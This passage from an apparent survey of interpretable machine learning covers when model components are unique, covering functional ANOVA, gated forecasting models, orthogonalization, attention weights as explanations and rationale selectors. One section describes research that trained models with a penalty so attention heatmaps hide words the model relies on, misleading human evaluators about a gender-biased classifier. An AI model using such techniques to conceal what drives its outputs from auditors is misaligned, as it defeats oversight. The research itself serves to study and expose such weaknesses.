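The result depends on the population over which we average. For the AND function with independent inputs, the main effect of x₁ is 0.5 if x₂ equals 1 in half of cases, and 0.9 if x₂ equals 1 in 90% of cases. A hospital and a clinic with different patients could therefore report different main effects for the same model.

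When the inputs are dependent, uniqueness also requires enough variety in the data. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs fill a box and that their probability density there stays between two positive constants. Under these conditions, every component is unique. If x₂ always equals |x₁|, most of the box is empty, so the guarantee does not apply.

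### Gates in a forecasting model

*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) studies a narrower kind of interaction, in which one variable scales another's contribution. It starts from neural additive vector autoregression, which forecasts each variable in a time series by summing one contribution from each variable's recent history. Replacing a linear model's fixed coefficients with functions allows a relationship to strengthen, level off or reverse over the range of the data (*Forecast-Necessary Causal Discovery for Nonlinear Political Panel Data*, 2026).

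Kuskova and colleagues multiply each contribution by gates:

forecast = β + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) · Πₖ gⱼₖ(xₖ)

Here xⱼ stands for the last K values of the source variable j. The base function fⱼ gives the source's contribution before scaling, and each gate gⱼₖ scales that contribution by a positive function of another variable k, called a modulator. For example, an ozone forecast might use nitrogen dioxide as a source and temperature as its modulator. A gate of 1.5 on a hot day would raise nitrogen dioxide's contribution by half.

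Some changes to the base functions and gates leave each product and its interpretation unchanged. We can double a base function and halve one of its gates, reorder the gates, or insert a gate that always equals 1. Kuskova and colleagues rule out the rescaling by requiring each gate to average 1 over the data. They rule out the constant gate by listing a modulator only if the product varies with it.

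### When the gates are unique

Their theorem concerns two versions of this model that give the same expected value everywhere in the data, both normalized in this way. The two versions must have the same modulators, gates and base functions if three conditions hold:

- The terms for different sources are separable. If we pick one function of each source and its possible modulators, each averaging zero, the functions can add up to zero only if every one of them is zero.
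- The support is full-dimensional. The variables in each term can take any combination of values within their ranges, with positive probability density throughout.
- The base functions and gates are continuous, the gates are positive, and no base function in use is zero over a whole region.

The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract one version from the other. The differences between corresponding terms add up to zero, so by separability each difference is zero. Continuity and full support extend this from almost every point to every point.
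2. A variable is a modulator exactly when the term varies with it. The terms are equal, so their modulators are the same.
3. Fix the source at a value where its base function is not zero. The products of the gates in the two versions now differ by at most a constant factor. Because the support contains every combination of values, we can vary one modulator while holding the others still, which shows that each gate also matches its counterpart up to a constant. Both gates average 1, so the constant is 1. Dividing the gates out shows that the base functions match as well.

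Separability is a demanding condition. Kuskova and colleagues prove that it holds when the sources and modulators are independent and no variable appears in more than one term, which is rarely true of real time series. They also extend part of the result to modulators that several sources share, by using the functional ANOVA and keeping only the components that involve each term's own source. This extension still excludes a variable that is a source in one term and a modulator in another. Otherwise a product can move between two terms, as it could between NIMO's corrections:

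x₁(1 + ½x₂) + x₂ = x₁ + x₂(1 + ½x₁)

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Every gate is then positive and averages 1, and the support is as rich as possible. Yet x₂ modulates x₁ in the left-hand version, while the right-hand version reverses these roles. Kuskova and colleagues fitted a model with a gate for every pair of source and modulator in their simulations. Because this model can express both versions, the theorem does not strictly cover it.

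The second condition fails when modulators move together. Suppose two modulators u and v are always equal, and take gates proportional to eᵃᵘ and eᵇᵛ. Wherever data exist, their product is proportional to e⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ᵘ, so only the sum of the exponents matters:

| Exponents (a, b) | Apparent modulators | Product at u = v = 1 | Product at u = 1, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | both | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| (2, 0) | u only | 7.4 | 7.4 |
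| (0, 2) | v only | 7.4 | 1 |

Dividing each gate by its average changes the product only by a constant factor, which the base function absorbs. The three versions differ in the last column, which covers cases that never occur in the data. More data of the same kind would therefore not distinguish them, just as it could not determine the coefficients when the rank condition failed.

### Effective rank and the two-seed check

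Modulators in real data are seldom exactly equal, so Kuskova and colleagues measure how close their values come to filling fewer dimensions than they should. Two modulators with two past values each give four numbers. Their covariance matrix has four eigenvalues, which are the variances along four perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. For a flat spectrum of 1, 1, 1 and 1, where the data vary equally in all four directions, it is 16/4 = 4. For a concentrated spectrum of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 16/13.72, or about 1.2. Researchers can calculate it before they fit a model.

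Kuskova and colleagues treat a high effective rank as necessary for recovering the gates, but not sufficient. Covariance doesn't capture all nonlinear dependence. For example, if x is symmetric around zero, the standardized versions of x and |x| have an effective rank of 2 out of 2, even though x completely determines |x|.

A low effective rank is also hard to interpret, because it can come from correlation between modulators or from correlation between successive values of the same modulator. Two identical modulators have an effective rank of 2 if their successive values are uncorrelated, and two independent modulators have an effective rank of only 2.2 if each has a correlation of 0.9 between its successive values. In the second case, the data are sufficient to distinguish the modulators but may not be sufficient to determine which past value matters.

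The second tool is a check after training. Researchers fit the model twice from different seeds and compare the strongest modulators in each fit. If these differ, either at least one fit is wrong or the data do not determine a unique answer.

Agreement is weaker evidence because two fits can share a mistake. Both may lack the true modulator, or both may use pairwise gates for an interaction among three variables. Two fits may also agree by luck, which would happen a third of the time if each landed at random on one of three candidates. Their shared architecture and training method may favor one solution among many that fit equally well. Agreement between different methods has the same weakness. In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) fitted additive models to California house prices by several methods, and the methods that converged produced the same functions. The data may have determined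 these functions, but a shared bias toward smooth curves could also explain the match.

### Simulations and real data

Kuskova and colleagues tested their model on a simulated system with four independent variables besides the target. Two of them contribute to the target, and each of the other two modulates one of these contributions. None of the five runs identified both modulators with 1,000 time steps, four did with 5,000, and all five did with 25,000 and with 100,000. The shapes of the gates improved more slowly. Between 1,000 and 100,000 time steps, the error fell from 0.31 to 0.27 for one gate and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the other.

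They then made the two modulators increasingly correlated, using 25,000 time steps and ten seeds. The effective rank fell from 3.00 to 1.54. Success was erratic at intermediate correlations, and no seed succeeded at correlations of 0.99 or 1. Keeping the best fit from several restarts in each run did not prevent these failures.

A comparison with other models shows how little forecast accuracy reveals about the gates:

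| Model | Mean squared error at 100,000 steps | Runs that found the true interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no interactions | 0.172 | cannot represent them |
| Black-box network | 0.0106 | exposes none |
| Additive plus pairs | 0.0106 | 15 of 15 |
| Gated | 0.0106 | 12 of 15 |

The noise alone accounts for an error of 0.01, so the last three models are all close to the best possible. The black-box network forecast as well as the gated one without exposing any modulators. (Whether the forecast needs a particular contribution at all is a separate question, the subject of forecast-necessity testing in *Beyond Coefficients* (2026).)

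The gated model missed the true interactions three times, all with the same seed, at 5,000, 25,000 and 100,000 time steps. Kuskova and colleagues describe instability across fits as characteristic of interactions that the data cannot identify. But the model found the true interactions with the other four seeds on the same kind of data, so the cause here was probably the training run. Disagreement between seeds is a reason to distrust a fit's modulators, but it doesn't prove that the data cannot identify the interactions.

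Kuskova and colleagues argue that the gated model's advantage is its guarantee of uniqueness, which they say no other model in the comparison has. But under Ferrere and colleagues' conditions, the components of the model with pairs are also unique once they follow the functional ANOVA convention. That model also found the interactions more often.

The true modulators are unknown in real data, so the tests rely on expectations from outside the model. The clearest success was on hourly air-quality records from four stations in Beijing. Atmospheric chemistry suggests that temperature should modulate the effect of nitrogen dioxide on ozone. Temperature was the strongest modulator at all four stations, with a score 2 to 59 times that of the runner-up, and the result was stable across seeds. The effective rank was just above 4 at each station.

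The same records gave a different result for particles. Kuskova and colleagues expected wind speed to modulate the link from fine particles to coarser ones, but dewpoint ranked first at three of the four stations and wind speed at none. Dewpoint's rank would fit the growth of particles in humid air. The effective rank was about 3 or less in each case. They present the contrast as support for the diagnostic, but it comes from only two questions, each repeated at four stations in one city. And if dewpoint is the modulator, the model was right where the diagnostic predicted it would fail.

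Kuskova and colleagues predicted that, across 265 countries and regions, investment would modulate the effect of natural-resource income on economic growth. The effective rank was high, at 4.47, but investment ranked first with one seed and trade openness ranked first with the other. The gated model also forecast slightly worse than the additive one, with an error of 1.26 against 1.19. They conclude that there is no evidence of a strong interaction that the model can recover reliably, but such an interaction may still exist.

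The last test used the daily volatility of eight stock indices, which rise and fall together, with correlations of up to 0.94. The effective rank was below 2 for all four markets they forecast, and they predicted in advance that recovery would fail. Two seeds gave the same strongest modulator only 44% of the time. They had expected the modulators' scores within a single fit to be close, but the strongest scored 1.9 to 5.8 times as high as the next, so one fit seen alone would have looked reliable.

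### Orthogonalization as a repair

When several versions of a model make the same predictions, a convention can select one of them. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) does this for models that add a linear part to a neural network. The network can also learn linear effects, so the coefficients of the linear part may be too small or too large, or even have the wrong sign. *A Functional Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024) describes a case in which the network took over almost all of the linear effect.

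Rügamer's method, post-hoc orthogonalization, begins once training has ended:

1. Regress the network's output on the inputs of the linear part, using the training data.
2. Add the resulting coefficients to those of the linear part.
3. Subtract the fitted values from the network's output.

The second and third steps cancel in the sum, so predictions on these data don't change. Earlier versions imposed the same separation during training, which could erase the network's contribution entirely when a training batch had fewer cases than the linear part had inputs.

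*LiD-GLM* (Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues, 2026) limits how quickly the network part of its model can vary and starts training from an ordinary regression. Both steps discourage the network from taking over linear effects, but the paper still applies an adapted form of Rügamer's method to make the coefficients unique.

By convention, whatever a linear function can explain belongs to the linear part. This makes the coefficient unique for a given dataset, but the coefficient then summarizes the function over those data. For the function x³, observed at −1, 0 and 1, the linear coefficient is 1. Adding observations at −2 and 2 raises it to 3.4, although the function is the same.

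Siems and colleagues use a different convention, which penalizes correlation between contributions. When two inputs were identical, the penalty made the model rely on only one, which varied from seed to seed. When the correlation was 0.9, the model more often relied on the input that determined the target. Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other nonlinearly, and found such dependence in a simulation. They recommend giving experts several models of similar accuracy instead of one that a convention has selected.

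A convention can also override an answer that the data determine. Suppose age z affects a brain measurement x = z + e, where e is variation unrelated to age, and the outcome is y = x. Because x and z are not perfectly correlated, the data show that x contributes everything and z contributes nothing beyond it. Orthogonalizing x against z nevertheless attributes only e to x and the rest to age.

Orthogonalization removes the ambiguity from concurvity, but Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) prove in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* that it also removes any effect of the second variable that runs through the first. If the first variable is age and the second is a brain scan, orthogonalization estimates the scan's residual effect, after removing everything age could predict, rather than its direct effect. The residual effect might be useful in a fairness audit,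 but a study of how aging changes the brain would lose the effect it was meant to measure.

To estimate the direct effect, Pfeuffer and colleagues train the network on one part of the data, then refit only its last layer together with the other variables on a separate part. In simulations, this method needed fewer examples than training everything at once to approach the true direct effect. But when the image encoded the other variable perfectly, the estimate did not converge at any sample size. The estimate of the residual effect still converged, because that effect does not depend on how one divides what the two variables share.

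## Attention weights

Attention is the operation with which a language model combines information from different words. Its weights are also coefficients that the network computes from its input. Because they are positive and add up to 1, they can look like shares of importance, and people often display them as a heatmap over the text. If the darkest word in a negative film review is "waste", a reader may conclude that this word made the model call the review negative.

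### One attention head, step by step

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each position. Every layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formulas. A head updates position i as follows:

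1. It multiplies the position's vector xᵢ by one learned matrix to get a query qᵢ, and every vector xⱼ by a second matrix to get a key kⱼ.
2. It scores each pair by the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key.
3. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
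4. A third matrix turns each xⱼ into a value vⱼ, and the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights: hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.
5. The layer joins the results of all its heads and multiplies them by an output matrix.
6. It adds the product to the old vector xᵢ. This is the residual addition. A small network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer starts from the result.

Several of these steps can make a weight a poor measure of how much a word mattered. Earlier layers mix information across positions before a head in a later layer computes its queries and keys. The vector at "film" may therefore hold information about "waste", so a large weight on "film" could mean that the head draws on either word. The value vectors also differ in length. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.5 from a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5.

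The residual connection adds a position's old vector to the head's output, so a word can affect the output at its own position even if its attention weight is zero. Later layers can amplify what the head added, cancel it or leave it unused. Mixing information across positions is a separate problem, because a position's vector then no longer represents only its own word.

### Different weights, same output

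Suppose a head reads three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) all give a weighted sum of 2. A heatmap of the first set would leave out the middle token, and a heatmap of the second would show nothing else. (Softmax never produces an exact zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.)

With n tokens and value vectors of d numbers each, alternative weights must satisfy d equations to keep the output the same and one more to keep their sum at 1. If n is greater than d + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, and the weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions that leave the output unchanged. The example has one such direction, (1, −2, 1). A head that attends to 1,000 tokens with value vectors of 64 numbers has at least 935. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough change in any of these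 directions keeps them positive. The cause is the same as when the rank condition fails for coefficients.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2020) studies this ambiguity and proposes "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that the values cancel out. In the example, projecting the weights onto the list of values turns all three sets into (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which still gives 2. Effective attention is therefore unique for a given output, but it need not add up to 1, and it can assign weight to tokens that contributed nothing to the sum. With the weights (0, 1, 0), the first and third tokens receive 1/7 and 3/7.

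So far the weights could take any values, but a real head computes them from queries and keys. Suppose the keys of the three tokens are also 1, 2 and 3. A query q then gives the scores q, 2q and 3q, so the weights rise from the first token to the third, fall, or are all equal. Only equal weights give an output of 2, so in this case the output determines the weights. If the keys are instead 1, 0 and 1, every query gives the first and third tokens equal weights, so the output is always 2.

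A head must also use the same matrices for every input. Matrices that produce different attention weights on one sentence may give the wrong output on another. Two networks that compute the same function on every input might therefore have to use the same attention weights, even though many sets of weights would give the same output on any single sentence.

Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, proves that this is generally true for a stripped-down transformer with one head per layer and no residual addition, no networks between the attention layers and no masks (which stop a position from drawing on later ones). If two such networks with the same number of layers compute the same function, their scores match for every pair of tokens, outside a negligible set of parameter settings, so their attention weights agree on every input. The query and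 key matrices can still differ, because doubling one and halving the other leaves the scores unchanged.

The proof uses nearly identical tokens. If two tokens differ from their average by a small amount ε, the first layer moves the average by an amount proportional to ε² and shrinks the difference to an amount proportional to ε³. The second and third layers then move the average by amounts proportional to ε⁶ and ε¹⁸. Because these shifts are on different scales, one can determine the first layer's scores, subtract its effect, and go on to the second.

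The same separation makes the later scores very hard to measure. With ε at 0.1, the third layer's contribution is on the order of 10⁻¹⁸. Konda simulated a network in which everything was known except one quantity in the last layer. When the output noise rose from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻⁷, the relative error in the estimate of that quantity rose from 0.5% to 131%. The theorem also has exceptions. If one layer makes all tokens identical on every input, each later layer gives them equal weights whatever its query and key matrices are, so those matrices cannot be recovered from the function.

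Konda's result settles whether attention weights are unique for this class of networks, but transformers used in practice also have residual additions, many heads and feed-forward networks between the attention layers. The result also doesn't establish whether a large weight means a large influence, because even a unique weight can be large and multiply a value vector close to zero.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

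Researchers had debated that second question in a series of 2019 papers. Most of the experiments used an older design. A recurrent network called an LSTM reads the text in both directions, a single attention layer combines the resulting vectors, and an output layer makes the prediction. This design should make the weights easier to interpret, since no residual path goes around the attention layer and only the output layer follows it. But each vector can contain information from the whole text.

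In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word. Across seven text classification datasets, the average agreement was between 0.08 and 0.47, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the agreement rose to between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that the LSTM's mixing of information across words caused much of the disagreement.

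Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different weights should lead to different predictions, and tested this by overwriting the weights of trained networks. In one negative film review, the network's own weights highlighted "waste". Weights that highlighted "was" instead gave the same prediction, and shuffling the weights at random changed it by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each text, they then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The weights they found often differed by nearly the largest possible amount. An exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. A few telltale words apparently decided the positive cases, and changing the weights in those cases did change the output.

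Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not the ground truth about importance, and that the network might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and ran the output layer again. In models that weigh the sentences of a document, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This may be partly because several sentences in a document can each be enough to classify it.

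They then removed vectors one at a time, starting with the highest weight, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. For comparison, they also ranked the vectors by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixed information across words, removing vectors in gradient order changed the class sooner than removing them in attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without this mixing, far fewer removals were enough, and ranking by weight generally worked as well as ranking by gradient or better.

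The arithmetic of a weighted average explains why a large weight can have little effect even on this narrower test. Removing token j and rescaling the rest moves the sum from h to

h + (h − vⱼ) · αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)

Removing a token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 changes the output by an amount that depends on the token's weight and on how far its value is from the weighted average. With values 1, 2 and 3 and weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the output is 2. Removing the middle token, which has 80% of the weight, leaves the output at 2, while removing the first token, which has 10%, raises it to about 2.11.

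Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the attention weights from the part of the network that computes them. Choosing new weights separately for each text allows a great deal of freedom, and it does not produce an alternative model that would use those weights. They also argued that a second explanation does not make the first one false, and they proposed four tests.

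The first test replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, since we can't learn much about a model's predictions from weights it doesn't need. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

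For the second test, they trained the same network from eight seeds to see how much the attention weights vary when only the seed changes. The weights were surprisingly stable on short film reviews but varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those notes less remarkable.

The other two tests go together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second network, the adversary, to reproduce the first one's predictions with weights as different as possible. Unlike the earlier search, this required one set of parameters to work for all texts. They then took the weights of both networks and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify informative words, they should help the simpler model. These are its F1 scores:

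| Weights imposed on the simpler model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights of the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights of the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model predicted better with the original attention weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself, so the original weights are not arbitrary. But the test shows that they pick out words that predict the label, which is a fact more about the texts than about the LSTM. Adversaries with clearly different attention weights predicted as well as the original networks. On long film reviews, one scored 0.906 against the original's 0.902, although their weights differed by 0.41 out of a possible 0.69. An accurate network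 can therefore have attention weights that are a poor guide to which words matter.

Adversaries of this kind may be harder to train on other tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method did not produce different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wiegreffe and Pinter partly agreed with the other side. They confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, and wrote that this should give pause to anyone who wants one true, faithful interpretation from attention.

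### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can choose in advance which words a heatmap will leave out. They added a penalty to the training objective:

−λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

The penalty is zero when those words receive no weight and grows without limit as they approach all of it. In each task, the forbidden words were ones that the model needed for its full accuracy. The LSTM models gave these results with λ at 0.1:

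| Task and forbidden words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy and weight on the words | With the penalty: accuracy and weight on the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon; gender words | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| Gender of a biography's subject; pronouns | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, almost 0% |
| Sentiment of a review with an unrelated sentence added; the review | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |

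In the first two tasks, the models lost no accuracy when the weight on the words fell almost to zero. In the third, reducing this weight lowered accuracy by 16 points, though it stayed above the chance level that the model reached without the review.

Pruthi and colleagues also investigated how the information got through. In the LSTM models, it could flow into the vectors of neighboring words, which the penalty did not cover. In models where they blocked this flow, the vectors of the forbidden words tended to grow longer, which compensated for their small weights. One such model, which applied attention directly to separate word vectors, identified gender with 99.2% accuracy while giving the pronouns 0.8% of the weight. Other workarounds varied across random seeds.

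In a study with human participants, the altered heatmaps persuaded people that a heavily biased occupation classifier did not rely on gender. An ordinary developer has no reason to add the training penalty that altered the heatmaps, so these experiments do not show that heatmaps usually mislead. However, readers cannot use a heatmap to rule out that a model relies on a word unless they also know how the developer trained the model.

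### Attention weights as predictors

Large language models have hundreds of attention heads, and a common shortcut is to average their weights. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) looked for a more reliable way to identify which parts of a prompt influenced an answer, meaning that removing them would make the model less likely to generate that answer. Measuring this directly requires running the model many times for every answer, so they instead learned how much to rely on each head.

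Their method, AT2, gives each source (a sentence or token in the prompt) the score

score = Σ θₕ · (weight of head h on the source)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. To find the coefficients θₕ, the researchers took 2,000 examples and ran the model 32 times on each, hiding about half of the sources at random each time. They then chose the coefficients that made the summed scores best match the resulting changes in the answer's probability. This takes about 64,000 runs but is done only once for each model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

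Heads differ greatly in usefulness. When a model was asked for the length of a player's shortest field goal in a football game report, one head put high weight on the three distances that belonged to that player, while two others put high weight on apparently unrelated text. Averaging across heads counts them all equally, and for Phi-3.5-mini the average poorly predicted the effect of removing sources. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove sources many times for each new answer. Its coefficients worked nearly as well when learned on a general collection of instructions as when learned on the task itself.

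Keeping only the passages AT2 scored highest also improved the model's answers to questions that require combining two passages. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied AT2 to a model's written reasoning to find which sentences influenced the final answer.

These results are good evidence that attention weights contain information about influence. They don't justify reading a heatmap directly as a measure of influence, because the weights predict well only after being calibrated against real removals. A head with a large coefficient also may not carry the influence itself, since it could attend to the same passages as another head that does.

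### Separating relevance from contribution

Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, start from a different weakness. A passage can closely resemble a question without helping to answer it, so a head may give it a high weight even though its contribution is useless or harmful. They therefore multiply each weighted value by a gate gⱼ between a small minimum and 1:

h = Σⱼ αⱼgⱼvⱼ

The network computes the gate from the query and the key and learns it from the prediction task alone. The products αⱼgⱼ do not have to add up to 1, so the model can reduce one item's weight without increasing the others.

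They tested this on a model that ranks sentences by whether they support the answer to a question. Without gates, the average attention weight was 0.0129 for supporting sentences, 0.0136 for misleadingly similar ones and 0.0194 for random ones, so a heatmap would have highlighted random sentences most and supporting sentences least. With gates, the average gate value was 0.89 for supporting sentences, 0.51 for similar ones and 0.47 for random ones.

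The ranking barely improved. Its score, which would be 1 if a supporting sentence always came first, rose from 0.911 to 0.914, an increase smaller than the variation between seeds. Across the 32 combinations of model and dataset in the main experiments, learning the gates helped in 18, hurt in 12 and made no visible difference in 2. The model without gates ranked sentences almost as well, so it presumably discounted irrelevant sentences outside the attention weights, such as in their values or in later layers.

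The gates are therefore a better guide than the weights to which sentences support an answer. But they multiply value vectors of different lengths, so neither the gate nor the product of gate and weight measures how much an item contributes.

### Keeping words apart from context

Transformers could also avoid mixing words in the first place. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, divide the vector at each position into a token stream and a context stream. In the strictest version, the token stream keeps each word's original vector through all layers, and everything the network computes goes into the context stream. The heads take their values only from the token stream, so a weight on "film" multiplies only information about "film".

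In a small language model, freezing the token stream raised the prediction loss by only about 3%, from 2.58 with a single ordinary stream to 2.66. Restricting the exchange of information between heads raised the loss by 2.5% to 8%, depending on how strict the restriction was.

In the frozen version, attention patterns directly show which tokens influence a position through their values, but not which tokens influence the weights, because the queries and keys come from both streams together. Kerce and Fox's broader claim, that the patterns directly reveal which tokens influence each position, therefore holds only for the values. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", a head at "it" might favor "key" because of the word "used", which would then influence the result without receiving any weight. The context stream also carries information from earlier layers around each head, as the residual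 path does in an ordinary transformer.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, tested a related design on sentences like this one, using models with 13 to 22 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The best head in the separated model gave the most weight to the correct noun in 48.3% of 29 cases, hardly more than the 46.9% for the best head in a standard transformer. The separated model's five best heads were all in two neighboring layers, while the standard model's were scattered. The separated model's heads also kept their preference more often when the two nouns swapped places, 42% of the time compared with 19%.

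Kerce and Fox also switched off the heads that tracked word order, to see whether the model still preferred "key" to "box". They report a standardized effect of −0.158 for the separated model and −0.298 for the standard one, and conclude that separation keeps word order and meaning apart. But the separated model's average preference for the right noun was tiny to begin with, and it fell 86%, from 0.0058 to 0.0008. A third model with tighter restrictions had the largest standardized effect, −0.672, but lost only 66% of its preference. The separated model's small effect is therefore weak evidence that its handling of meaning survived.

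### What attention weights can support

The weights come closest to explaining a prediction when a model processes each word separately, has one attention layer and ends in a linear output layer. The score for a class is then a constant plus Σⱼ αⱼcⱼ, where αⱼ is the weight on word j and cⱼ is the score that word would add if it had all the weight. Each product αⱼcⱼ is therefore word j's exact contribution to the score. The word with the largest weight may still contribute little. If "the" has a weight of 0.7 and a cⱼ of 0.1, it contributes 0.07, while "awful" with a weight of 0.3 and a cⱼ of −4 contributes −1.2. The products are therefore better to display than the weights. Where only the weights are available, the results of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith suggest that the weights rank words reasonably well in models that process each word separately.

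In an ordinary transformer, attention weights describe one step of the computation exactly. They are the proportions in which a head combined the vectors at different positions. They are useful for forming a hypothesis about what a head does, such as that it copies numbers from a report. They are adequate evidence that a passage influenced an answer once someone has calibrated them against the effects of removing parts of similar text, as AT2 does. With a frozen token stream, a weight also identifies the word whose information the head used, but not the words that caused the head to attend to it.

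Even with these designs, a low attention weight is not enough to show that a model ignored a word. Someone who wants to know whether a hiring model uses gender should change the gendered words in an application and see whether the prediction changes.

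## Selected parts of the input that give away the answer

A stricter design than attention removes most of the input before the prediction. One network, the selector, reads the whole input and keeps a small part of it, such as a few words of a review. A second network, the predictor, receives only that part and predicts the label. Researchers usually train the two together to predict accurately while keeping little of the input. The design's main attraction, according to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), is that unselected input cannot contribute to the prediction.

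The predictor receives only the parts of the input that the selector keeps. But the selector processes the whole input, so its choice of which parts to keep can encode the answer for the predictor.

### One pixel is enough

Suppose the selector recognizes whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, then keeps only the left corner pixel for a cat and the right corner pixel for a dog. The predictor learns that a pixel on the left means "cat". It is right whenever the selector is, although neither pixel shows any part of an animal. If cats and dogs are equally common, the pixel's position provides the full 1 bit of information about the animal, and its color provides none.

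Positions can hold much more information than that. The choice of one pixel out of 784 can distinguish 784 cases, or 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that training can favor encoding the label in the position. They assume that the input fully determines the label, that there are at least as many inputs as classes, and that the training objective penalizes each additional input the selector keeps. The best solution then keeps at most one input per case, because one is enough to identify the class and a second would add to the penalty. In their experiment, a method called L2X classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

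In text, punctuation can also give away the answer. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) considers a selector that keeps a period for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. In the paper's experiments, a trained selector kept ". looks", "no" and "no" from a review comparing a beer to swamp water. That selector received a predicted label as an extra input, so it only had to pass the label on.

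### What the choice adds to the values

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a general definition. A selection consists of the positions v that the selector kept and the values a at those positions. Let Eᵥ be 1 if the selector kept exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The selection does not encode the label if

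y is independent of Eᵥ, given xᵥ = a

Under this condition, once we know the selected values, learning that the selector chose them tells us nothing more about the label. Selections encode the label if the condition fails for some group of them that occurs with positive probability. It fails completely for the corner pixels, because we can't tell the animal from the color but can tell it from which corner was chosen.

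The definition also covers selections that look reasonable. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a marker of heart injury in the blood, can determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. If a selector keeps only the more informative image, its choice reveals the troponin result without displaying it. A doctor would see a relevant image but not learn that troponin mattered.

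Puli and colleagues reduce this case to three fair coin flips, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and matches b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. Suppose the selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. Someone who knows only a should expect the label to match it 70% of the time, because a matters in only half the cases. Someone who also knows that the selector chose a can infer that c is 1, which raises the figure to 90%.

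### Testing selections without the code

Jethani and colleagues' test, EVAL-X, trains a new predictor on inputs from which it hides each part at random with probability one half. Random gaps are unrelated to the label, so this predictor can learn only from the values. The researchers then give it the selections and compare its accuracy with that of the original predictor:

| Method and data | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
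|---|---|---|
| L2X, digits | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE, digits | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X, digits | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X, chest X-rays | 75.0% | 54.0% |

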